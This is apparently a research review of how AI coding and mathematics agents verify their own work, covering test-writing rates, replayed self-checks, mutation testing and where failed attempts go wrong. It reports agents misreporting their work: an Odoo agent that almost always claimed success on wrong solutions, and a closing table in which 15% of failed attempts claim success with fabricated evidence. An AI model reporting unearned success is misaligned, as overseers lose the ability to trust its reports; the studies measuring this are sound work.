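The models complied more fully when told to write tests than when told not to. Kimi still wrote test files in 148 of the 488 tasks where it had written them before being told to stop.

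The number of solved issues changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes is statistically significant. Resource use changed substantially for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, whose small reduction could be due to chance. Kimi's input fell by half and its model calls by 35%. Its total input divided by the number of solved issues fell from about 1.05 million tokens with the original prompt to 0.56 million with the new one.

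For these models and tasks, writing new test files took a good deal of extra computation and added at most a modest number of solutions. The files may still have helped, since both models that stopped writing them solved fewer issues. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2 for Kimi, and from a loss of 5.8 points to a gain of 2.2 for DeepSeek, so the results are consistent with a real loss of several points.

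Although GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, with the new prompt it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these results would probably change even if the same model ran twice with the same prompt. Each model ran only once per prompt, so the study can't separate chance from the effect of the tests.

The benchmark may also under-reward careful testing. SWE-ABS ran stricter tests on patches that had passed the benchmark and rejected about a fifth of them, many for missed edge cases. An agent that catches and fixes such a case through its own testing gets no higher score on the original benchmark.

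The biggest limit is that the instructions concerned only new files. An agent that created none could still run the project's existing tests or use a one-line command to see what the repaired function returns, and Chen and colleagues didn't count either. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) counted test runs in 7,745 public attempts at SWE-bench tasks by twelve models in four scaffolds, and found an average of 8.8 per task. Running code was common in every combination of model and scaffold. GPT-5.2 was one of the models, so its 2.4% is more likely to reflect a different way of testing than a lack of testing.

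### Tests in real pull requests

In a real project, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change for the maintainers to review. It can include tests that the project will keep and maintain, unlike the tests an agent writes on a benchmark. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, mostly in Python and the rest in Java. Among the pull requests that changed code under test, 49.6% also changed tests.

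Moran also measured how much of the agents' new code the existing tests would run. The tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they covered none. In those cases, an agent that relies on existing tests can see them all pass without having run any of the lines it changed. GPT-5.2's approach may therefore suit SWE-bench, where every task comes from a project with tests, better than it suits many ordinary projects.

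Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, used the same collection of pull requests and found that those with tests became more common over time. Pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete, but maintainers merged them at about the same rate as those without. Some agents included tests more often than others.

*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower percentage, but it measures who wrote the tests rather than how often agents test their work. The study examined 2,232 commits (saved sets of changes) that added tests to ten TypeScript projects. AI agents wrote all of the added tests in 16.4% of these commits, and people wrote at least some of them in the rest. The share ranged from 1.9% in a large Microsoft project with 608 contributors to 100% in a project with five. An agent could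 test every change it makes and still account for a small share if its human colleagues also write many tests. The study used the ten projects with the most AI-written tests, so the share in a typical project is probably lower.

The tests agents submit differ from the ones they write for their own use. In Yoshimoto and colleagues' sample, the median AI-written test had two assertions, compared with one for human-written tests. The files agents wrote for their own use in Chen and colleagues' study were mostly print statements. A pull request contains only the tests an agent chose to keep, so it leaves out any temporary script the agent ran and deleted. It also doesn't prove that the agent ran the tests it submitted.

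### Running the finished program

An agent can also check a program by running it from start to finish. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded whether agents that wrote TypeScript programs ever ran the accompanying demo script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% and GPT-5 in 53%, while Gemini Flash never did. GPT-5 did, however, run the TypeScript compiler about four times per trial. The compiler looks for mismatched types without running the program, so code that passes this check can still crash when it runs.

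The paper describes a demo rate that falls as models become more capable, but it had sorted the models by that rate. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern for writing test files.

Running a program is weaker evidence that it works if the agent changes the code afterward. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a project of the Alibaba Group, gave agents a running computer, phone or web application and asked them to build a working copy. It measured how often agents restarted their copy after the final code change and then looked at the result. Qwen3.8-Max did this in 47.5% of attempts, GLM-5.3 in 38.0%, GPT-6 Astra in 29.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 23.6%.

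The other attempts may well include earlier checks. Visual inspection was routine, and three of these models received a median of 53 images per attempt. But in most attempts, the agent did not look at the version it handed in. In one, an agent was copying an Android app that displays battery information. When it first launched the copy, the cycle count was missing and the row layout was broken. The agent edited the code to fix both, but the record ends before it restarted the app. The copy passed all the visual checks in the hidden evaluation but only 55.1% of the behavioural checks.

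The rate of final inspection is also not a reliable measure of quality. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate but the best overall score on the benchmark, 58.1%. It had explored the original applications more widely than the other models, which may have mattered more.

The same researchers measured verification as a share of all shell commands on a separate benchmark, where agents rebuild programs from scratch. A command counted as verification if it matched one of 62 patterns for known test runners or ran a script that the agent had written during the attempt. In both models that they trained on recorded attempts to copy applications, the share was higher at the end of training than at the first measurement.

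That suggests more checking, but the share also rises if an agent runs fewer commands for other purposes. The definition also wrongly counts a script the agent wrote to convert a data file as verification, and leaves out a one-line command that tests a function.

### Code in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers more often report whether a model runs code at all. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same Python environment. GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, although their accuracy differed by at most one point on three sets of competition problems. GPT-OSS wrote short snippets that built on earlier results, while MiniMax wrote longer programs that started from scratch each time.

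Some models almost never use the tool. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering had the same kind of access, but the smaller averaged 0.07 calls per attempt and the larger 0.00. How often a model calls the tool depends heavily on its training. After training on 16,000 solutions by GPT-OSS, the smaller model averaged 29.3 calls per attempt, compared with 1.2 after training on as many solutions by MiniMax. More calls don't always mean better reasoning or more checking.

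One of Cheng and colleagues' examples shows a tool call made purely as a check. The larger Qwen3 model had to count patterns, treating those that a symmetry turns into each other as the same. It used Burnside's lemma, which finds the number of distinct patterns by averaging over all the symmetries. The result must be a whole number, so the 2420/32 = 75.625 that the model calculated without code had to be wrong. The model then wrote a single program to verify the answer, but the program contained the same faulty assumptions and used integer division, which drops the fraction and gives 75. The model answered 75, and the correct answer was 88. A table of tool use would count this call the same as one that caught an error.

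Researchers can also measure checking by looking for it in what the model writes. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, had a language model judge the responses of three smaller models that solved puzzles and mathematical problems with code. The judge found verification in at least 96% of Qwen3-8B's responses, but backtracking, where a model gives up an unsuccessful approach and tries another, in only 44%. The 96% is the share of responses in which the judge recognised some checking, not a measure of how many programs the model ran to check its work.

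### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. Suppose an agent fixes a bug with 20 shell commands. Two of them run the project's existing tests, and one is a one-line command that prints what the repaired function returns. Chen and colleagues would record no test file. A count of test runs would give two, and the share of commands, the measure used in *RECREATIONWORLD*, would be 10%. Luo and colleagues would record that the agent checked its work.

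Counts of commands also depend on how much an agent does in each one. While building a copy of a text editor, Claude Opus 5 wrote a short loop that stepped through the original's menus and took eight screenshots in a single command. It later used one reusable script to capture the menus of both the original and its copy. Claude Opus 4.8 opened the menus and captured the windows through separate calls. Counting calls would make Opus 4.8 appear to inspect more, although the two models did much the same work.

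Instructions can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Asking for test files raised GPT-5.2's rate of writing them from 2.4% to 95.6%, a change nearly as large as the gap between the lowest and highest of the six models. A rate measured with a prompt that asks for tests therefore doesn't show how often the model writes them unprompted. Luo and colleagues found near-universal checking even with a prompt that doesn't ask for it.

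Few studies separate code that checks from code that computes, and even people find the two hard to tell apart. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,751 attempts at mathematics and science questions into steps, each a passage of text or a tool call. A language model gave each step one of six labels, such as planning, reasoning, tool use or verification. Three people labelled a sample of the same steps without seeing the model's labels, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 63.2% of the steps. The rules also label every tool call "tool use", even if the agent is running a test, so "verification" mainly covers checks that the agent carries out in words.

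*AlphaDiana* also shows how much an average depends on the way researchers combine attempts. If attempt *i* has *n*ᵢ steps, of which *v*ᵢ are verification, there are two natural ways to calculate the share over *N* attempts:

$$\text{pooled share} = \frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{average share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{v_i}{n_i}$$

The pooled share weights every step equally, so long attempts dominate it, while the average share weights every attempt equally. When Kimi-K2.6 ran in a scaffold called ZeroClaw on a set of very hard exam questions, the pooled share of verification for its wrong answers was 26.7% and the average share was 3.4%. One attempt contained 211 of the 217 verification steps.

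The 26.7% figure correctly describes the recorded steps, but it is badly misleading about what Kimi usually does. Tool use showed the same problem when another model, Gemma, worked in the same scaffold. All the tool use in Gemma's 75 wrong attempts came from a single attempt, so the pooled share was 61.0% while the average across attempts was 1.3%.

Most attempts can include a check even when checks make up a small share of all steps. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model look for errors in 2,857 wrong attempts by three models, some of them made without any tools. In 57.5% of these attempts, it found a check that used a faulty method or reached a faulty verdict, so at least that share included a check of some kind.

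## What a passed self-check says about correctness

Agents check nearly all of their work, so the fact that an agent ran a check is little evidence that the work is right. It is more useful to know how likely the work is to be right once the check has passed. Measuring this requires the evaluator's verdict on the version the agent checked, but a benchmark score covers only the final version, after any repairs. Luo and colleagues obtained the missing verdicts by replaying recorded runs.

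### Replaying a run to the first complete solution

Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. Three language models, acting as judges, read every trajectory without seeing its score and marked the first action that produced a candidate solution, meaning work complete enough to submit. A program that attempts the whole task counts, even if its first run gives a wrong answer or the agent calls it a draft, but an unfinished script doesn't. The judges marked a single tool call rather than a whole turn, because an agent may write a script with one call and test it with the next in the same turn. They found a candidate in 96% of trajectories.

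The judges also classified the first round of checks, which starts when the agent first checks the candidate and ends when it changes the work in response. They recorded an error if any check clearly showed a fault, even if other checks passed. Otherwise, one favourable result was enough for a pass, even if it was only a listing that showed the requested file in place.

Finally, the researchers reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the task's environment, through the one that completed the candidate. This rebuilt the files and settings as the agent had left them at that point, without calling the model. They then ran the official evaluator, which normally runs only on the end result. The replay worked for 2,498 of the 2,549 trajectories they tried.

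### What the checks caught and what they passed

Averaged over the ten models, agents checked the candidate in 99.53% of trajectories, and no model fell below 98%. Nearly all of these checks gave a usable result. They exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong candidates (48.9% to 71.5% across models). The candidate was wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported an error (85.5% to 98.7%), but right only 51.52% of the time when the checks passed (29.8% to 67.3%).

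| Model | Candidates right | Wrong candidates caught | Error signals correct | Right candidates passed | Passes correct | Caught errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 96% | 89% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 96% | 87% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 95% | 90% | 45% | 36% | 48% |
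| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 93% | 90% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 95% | 87% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 87% | 92% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 89% | 92% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 92% | 93% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Average | 32% | 61% | 93% | 90% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

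The four models with the best final results caught the smallest shares of their own wrong candidates. Their passed self-checks were still the most reliable, because more of their candidates were right in the first place. The low detection rates don't prove that strong models test badly, because each model checked only its own work, and a strong model's wrong candidates probably contain fewer blatant errors and more subtle ones.

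The labels behind these figures are imperfect. On 20 trajectories whose labels people had reviewed and corrected, the three judges were right 77% to 87% of the time. Across the whole set, all three agreed on the exact position of the candidate in 74% of trajectories and on the account of the checks in 85%. A majority vote settled 96% of cases, and the strongest judge's labels decided the rest. If the judges sometimes confused passes with errors at random, the checks would look less informative than they are. One judge, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents, and every run used the same scaffold, Terminus-2.

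### Why a pass is weak evidence

A pass counts as evidence only to the extent that right work passes more often than wrong work. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The probability that a candidate is right and passes is Pr(right) × Pr(pass | right), and the probability that it is wrong and passes is Pr(wrong) × Pr(pass | wrong). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a passing candidate is right:

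$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right. In the averages above, 90.25% of right candidates pass. No error appears in 38.57% of wrong candidates, and these also pass if we ignore the few checks without a usable result. The factor is 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3.

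On average, 31.9% of candidates were right before any check, which is odds of 0.47 to 1. A passed check multiplies those odds by 2.3, giving 1.1 to 1, or a probability of about 52%. For an agent whose candidates are right 80% of the time, the odds start at 4 to 1, and passing an equally good check raises them to about 9.4 to 1, or 90%.

This formula is only approximate when applied to averages over models, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. When applied to each of the ten models separately, it comes within one percentage point of the measured share of correct passes. The factor varies from 1.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5 to 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The calculation for 80% assumes that a better agent's checks work as well as the average ones here. With a factor of 1.8, a pass would raise the probability from 80% to 88%.

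Modestly better tests would not make a pass much more reliable for a weak agent. For a pass to raise the average agent's probability of being correct from 32% to 95%, its checks would have to catch about 98% of wrong candidates.

The same arithmetic applies to error signals, which look reliable in the table partly because most of the candidates were wrong. Checks reported an error in 61% of wrong candidates and at most 10% of right ones, so an error signal multiplies the odds that a candidate is wrong by about 6. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, only about 61% of error signals would be correct, and the other 39% would lead it to try to repair a working solution.

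### After a check exposes an error

Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors that their checks exposed. Repair rates varied far more between models than detection rates did, from 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.7% for GLM-5.2. Some errors may have gone unrepaired because the agent didn't notice them in the output. Across models, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. This is partly expected, because every successful repair is also a correct final solution, and a model that repairs well is probably good at the tasks in general.

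Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, with gains ranging from 14.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 36.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because of these gains, Luo and colleagues trained smaller models on a stronger model's checks and repairs.

The table also shows that the first round of checks accounts for only part of the gain. Multiplying each model's share of wrong candidates by its detection and repair rates gives the points it gained from repairing errors found in that round, which average about 18.5. The other seven or so most likely come from later rounds, which the judges did not classify. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about 20 of its 36.5 points from errors exposed in the first round. The calculation is approximate because the initial and final rates cover slightly different sets of runs. Still, the 51.52% describes only the first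 round of checks on a first draft, and an agent that keeps checking may find errors it missed earlier.

How much another check adds depends on which errors it can catch. If a second check were independent of the first, passing it would multiply the odds that the work is correct by 2.3 again, raising the average agent's probability of being correct from 52% to about 72%. But the same model writes both tests, so the second may well miss the same errors as the first.

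### Tests that repeat the mistake

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over 50 euros, and an agent takes this to mean 50 euros or more. It writes the condition `total >= 50` and then a test in which an order of exactly 50 euros ships free. The test passes, and 20 more tests based on the same misreading would pass too.

An agent that misreads an instruction can repeat the mistake in its tests, so the wrong code passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, the engineering term for parts that fail together because they share a cause. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, notes or tests. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread the instruction in the same way.

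An agent's tests can also be wrong because it usually writes them after the program and may mistake what the program does for what it should do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models' tests expose a bug less often when the models work from the buggy code than from a correct version. The study itself covers 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 methods in Java projects. Coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) was a useful indication of which models wrote better tests when the code was known to be correct, but it was no longer reliable when the code might already contain the bug. A test can run every line of a faulty function and record the wrong answer as the expected one.

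A reviewer that starts fresh avoids the author's misreading but may still fail to recognise wrong code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 finished pieces of code without knowing who wrote them. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. Seven reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong versions. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's acceptance rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for correct code than for wrong code. By the formula above, approval from one of the seven lenient reviewers multiplies the odds that the code is correct by at most 1.2.

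Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that they submitted wrong work. This is consistent with the factor of 2.3 from Luo and colleagues, which applies to the first check of a first draft. By the time an agent submits its work, it has usually fixed the errors its tests exposed, so most of the remaining errors are ones those tests can't detect.

### Tests that cover only the easy cases

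An agent can understand the task perfectly and still choose test inputs that any partly correct program would handle. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to choose inputs that expose faults in *VIBEPASS*. They collected 173 faulty programs that language models had written for competitive programming problems. Each passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so the faults appeared only on some inputs. About a third of the programs overlooked a special case, and most of the others had a wrong condition or an off-by-one error. They asked twelve models to write an input and its correct output as a test that the faulty program would fail.

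The researchers told the models that the program was wrong, but only 61.3% of the tests exposed the fault. The rate ranged from 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. An official test picked at random would have exposed the fault about 39% of the time.

The intermediate steps show that the models had trouble guessing where the program might break. They wrote a valid input 86.4% of the time, but only 63.8% of the inputs made the faulty program give a different answer from a correct one. Once a model had found such an input, it nearly always worked out the right output.

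An agent checking its own work isn't told that a bug exists. When the models first had to decide whether the program had a bug, they judged correctly in 71.4% of cases and produced a test that exposed the bug in 49.9%. Once told about the bug, a model wrote a successful test for 71.2% of the programs it had judged correctly and 33.6% of those it had misjudged. Asking an agent for more tests may therefore help least with the errors it doesn't suspect.

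A test that misses the fault can also make a repair less likely to succeed. When Bansal and colleagues asked models to repair the programs, the average success rate was 47.6% without any test and 41.6% when the model first wrote its own. In cases where the model's test was good, the loss disappeared, with success rates of 63.9% without a test and 64.2% with one. The benchmark prompts the models directly instead of running them as agents, so the figures measure reasoning about tests more than everyday practice, where an agent that can run the program has more ways to find a failing input. Each experiment also ran only once.

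Researchers can also plant faults in working software and count how many a set of tests catches, which is called mutation testing. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that write tests for real software issues. They started from the developers' correct fixes for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and had Claude Sonnet 4 introduce plausible errors. It could alter only files that the original fix had changed, and each faulty version had to fail at least one of the developers' tests for the issue. The researchers then had the model write ten sets of tests per task and kept the half of the faulty versions that those tests missed most often. More than three sets had missed each version they kept. This left 1,664 faulty versions in Python, and another 972 came from 300 tasks in nine other languages.

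Some of the planted faults show up only on particular inputs. If a program should send a batch when it reaches 50 items, changing `>=` to `>` makes no difference unless a test uses a batch of exactly 50. If access requires an administrator with a valid token, changing `and` to `or` lets in an administrator without one, but tests in which both conditions hold, or neither does, still pass.

When seven models wrote tests from scratch in mini-SWE-agent, their tests caught an average of 39.8% of the planted faults, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 63.7% and GPT-oss-120B at 25.6%. A more basic requirement is that a set of tests should fail on the original bug and pass on the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests did both in only 29.8% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1's in 10.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in Claude Code, a fuller scaffold with its own editing tools, where its tests caught 71.7% of the planted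 faults and met the basic requirement in 40.4% of tasks.

The detection rates in *SWE-Mutation* are for deliberately difficult faults. When Sun and colleagues used simple mechanical changes to the code instead, the same models caught 71.0% on average. Their measure may be too generous, though, because it doesn't require the tests to pass on the correct fix. Tests that fail on every version of the program would count as catching every fault.

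They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.8% of issues with its own tests and 81.6% with the developers' tests, while GPT-4.1 went from 37.6% to 51.2%. Better tests clearly help, but the developers' tests also decide whether an issue counts as solved, so some of the gain must come from seeing in advance what the evaluation requires.

A newer benchmark, *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 command-line programs, but no existing code, and asked for a full set of tests for each. It removes tests that reject the correct program, then counts how many planted faults the remaining tests catch. Each fault breaks a single requirement, and programs have 74 faults on average. In a separate task, the same agents wrote the programs themselves, and the last column shows how well those programs did on the reference tests.

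| Model | Planted faults caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

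The stronger models' tests were mostly valid but still missed about half of the faults or more. Misunderstanding the specification can't be the main reason, since programs written from the same text passed most of the reference tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program to settle any remaining doubt, the share of its tests that were valid rose to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

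In one case, the specification for a code-search tool allows the user to name several files, but a planted fault makes the tool ignore the second. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one file, so its test passed and it missed the fault. Egashira and colleagues often found that the models' tests covered the main functionality but left out combinations of inputs.

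Writing more tests seems to help when there are many requirements to cover. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference set, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. Zhao and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of tests and the faults they caught, but each test covered a single method, and most models wrote about ten at a time. At that scale, the choice of inputs probably matters more than the number of tests. The pooled tests of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 59% of the faults, only five percentage points more than those of Claude Opus 5 alone.

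These faults are narrower than many of the mistakes an agent makes, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. The detection rates therefore can't be used in place of the 61% that Luo and colleagues measured on agents' own errors. But they help explain why the strongest models had the lowest detection rates in that study. Stronger models generally catch more faults when all models are given the same ones, which fits the idea that their own wrong solutions are harder to expose.

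### Code that runs and a result that is wrong

Some checks pass because they confirm only that something happened. One of the programs in *TestSuiteBench* can generate a completion script, which lets a command-line shell finish half-typed commands. A planted fault makes it produce a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for one for the Elvish shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the Zsh script passed.

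This kind of mistake is easier to make when the agent writes code only to get some other task done. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, set up a fictional company in Odoo, software that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. An agent with a command line and access to the database had to carry out instructions such as filling two chair orders within a deadline and a budget, while keeping a minimum profit margin. The researchers ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios and compared the final database with the one a correct solution would produce.

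On ten easy scenarios, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. It did much worse as the researchers added constraints. In one harder task, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent instead filtered for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name. The filter ran without errors and returned a list. A check that reused the filter would have confirmed the list, but printing each listed vendor's country would have exposed the mistake.

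In another scenario, the policy said that an employee's days off had to be consecutive. The agent scheduled separate days and reported that it had completed the request. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, poor or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback. A wrong field name or a badly formed request produces an error message immediately, so the agent corrects it. Odoo accepts separate days off or an order from the wrong vendor without an error, because the policy is only in the agent's instructions. The researchers suggest that training on code makes this worse by teaching models to treat a program that runs as a completed task.

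That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. It gives no count of the false reports, and 20 scenarios with two models from 2025 are too few to establish a rate.

Feedback about the business itself can also mislead an agent that starts from a false belief. One agent was asked to scrap a batch of circuit boards damaged by condensation. It inferred from the water damage that the boards had been in a fridge, but the company had no such storage location and kept them in the warehouse with everything else. The agent's database query for boards in the fridge worked correctly and found none, so the agent concluded that somebody had already thrown them away.

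## Whether single steps are right, in software and in mathematics

When the agent looked for damaged circuit boards in a fridge that didn't exist, its query ran correctly, but the step was still a mistake. An evaluator that checks only the final database can show that the task failed, but not which step was wrong. To find that step, someone has to decide what makes a step wrong and then go back through the trajectory.

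### What counts as a wrong step

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) calls a step a decisive error if replacing it with some other step, and leaving everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. If one long command could do the whole task, the first step of almost any failed attempt would be a decisive error, because that command could have replaced it. The annotators therefore marked a step only if the agent had settled on a wrong direction, and not while it was still weighing several possibilities.

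Two annotators applied this rule to 102 failed attempts at real software tasks and agreed well on the earliest decisive error (kappa 0.78). For 30 of the attempts, they wrote a corrected version of the marked step without consulting the reference solution and let the agent continue from there. The agent completed the task all 30 times. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but not that each was the only cause of failure. The corrections may also have given the agent more help than it needed, because the annotators knew how each attempt had failed.

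Mathematics offers other ways to judge a step. A researcher can list the steps of a reference solution and look for them in the agent's solution, but an agent that uses a different valid method will seem to have left steps out. A process reward model, which is trained on annotated steps, can score each step without a reference solution, but it may miss a gap in the argument if every step looks fine on its own. A proof checker verifies steps without relying on judgment, but the whole argument must be written in a formal language.

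None of these methods involves asking the agent whether it thinks a step is right. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that by checking an agent's prose explanations of its answers, in which each sentence was a claim the agent apparently took to be true. One question was whether a C++ program could read past the end of a string. The program's loop continued while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`, and in several runs the agent said that the second condition kept the access within bounds. But the program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`, so the read is unsafe if the loop starts beyond the end of the string.

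Sistla and colleagues had a language model translate an agent's explanations into logical statements, then used a program-analysis tool to test whether those statements supported the agent's conclusion. The tool validated the reasoning in 13 of 20 cases about uninitialised variables. In another 20 cases, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong in eight, and the tool caught six of those errors. The samples are small, and the method tests only whether the conclusion follows from the agent's claims, not whether the claims are true of the code.

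Language models are not very good at finding wrong steps, even when they know that the attempt failed. In Li, Yao and colleagues' *CodeTracer* (2026), people labelled the wrong steps in thousands of coding attempts. When GPT-5 read the records directly, it found 21.5% of those steps, and only 16.7% of the steps it flagged had been labelled wrong. These figures rose to 51.5% and 45.0% when software first arranged the record as a tree, separating steps that changed something from steps that only gathered information. The best version of Wang and colleagues' tool named the exact step in 55.9% of cases and came within three steps of it in 70.6%.

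### Where software attempts go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when errors begin. It covers 1,794 attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with more than 63,000 steps, by seven models in three scaffolds. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agent failed in 1,184 of the attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for these, and two people independently reviewed each attempt and settled the final version. The reviewers agreed closely on where the errors occurred (weighted kappa of at least 0.94), although starting from the same draft probably raised their agreement.

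The annotators marked up to three points in each failed attempt: the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never correctly recovered), and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The median failed attempt had 27 steps. Half of the attempts had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had passed the point of no return by about step 12. Among attempts that showed any visible sign, the first one appeared at a median of about step 16.

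Agents usually had fewer steps in which to recover than the medians of 7 and 12 suggest. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, because a difference between medians need not equal the median difference. For example, if three attempts make their decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 20 and pass the point of no return at steps 4, 12 and 21, the medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 1, 5 and 1, so the median gap is 1. In 239 attempts, however, the gap was more than ten steps.

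Annotators also label the point of no return in hindsight. If an agent had corrected its mistake at step 30, they would not have placed the point at step 12. The label marks where agents stopped recovering in practice, and a better agent might still have recovered later.

In one attempt, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took as a sign of success. But the agent was still outside the repository, and from steps 7 to 22 it wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to save the work with `git add -A`, which failed because the folder was not in a Git repository. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

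Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of the failed attempts, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or ability, and in 9.4% the environment caused the error. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an untested assumption about the task or the environment. Misread output and disregarded evidence together accounted for 8.5%. Agents in this sample therefore failed more often because they hadn't checked a belief than because they had misjudged the result of a check.

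Another attempt shows how such a belief can survive a check. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared with particular access rights. It first tried `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, but got an error because `sudo` was not installed. It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, got the same error and concluded that it had no permission to create the folder. But the shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds, so the error showed that the agent had just created the folder. The agent then created a second folder in the wrong place, its home directory, set the correct access rights on it and displayed them to verify the result.

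In 42 of the 102 attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled, the agent made the decisive error while locating the code to change, and in 43 it did so while writing the change. Only 11 errors arose during verification, and the other six involved tools or commands. Most of the errors therefore already existed when the agent began to verify its work.

### What agents do after the mistake

Few agents stop soon after the point of no return. Zhao and colleagues recorded what each agent mainly did in its remaining steps.

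| Main activity | Share of failed attempts | Median steps left | Share of all remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 9 | 15% |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 21 | 39% |
| Gives up | 18% | 2 | 4% |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 17 | 29% |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 | 13% |

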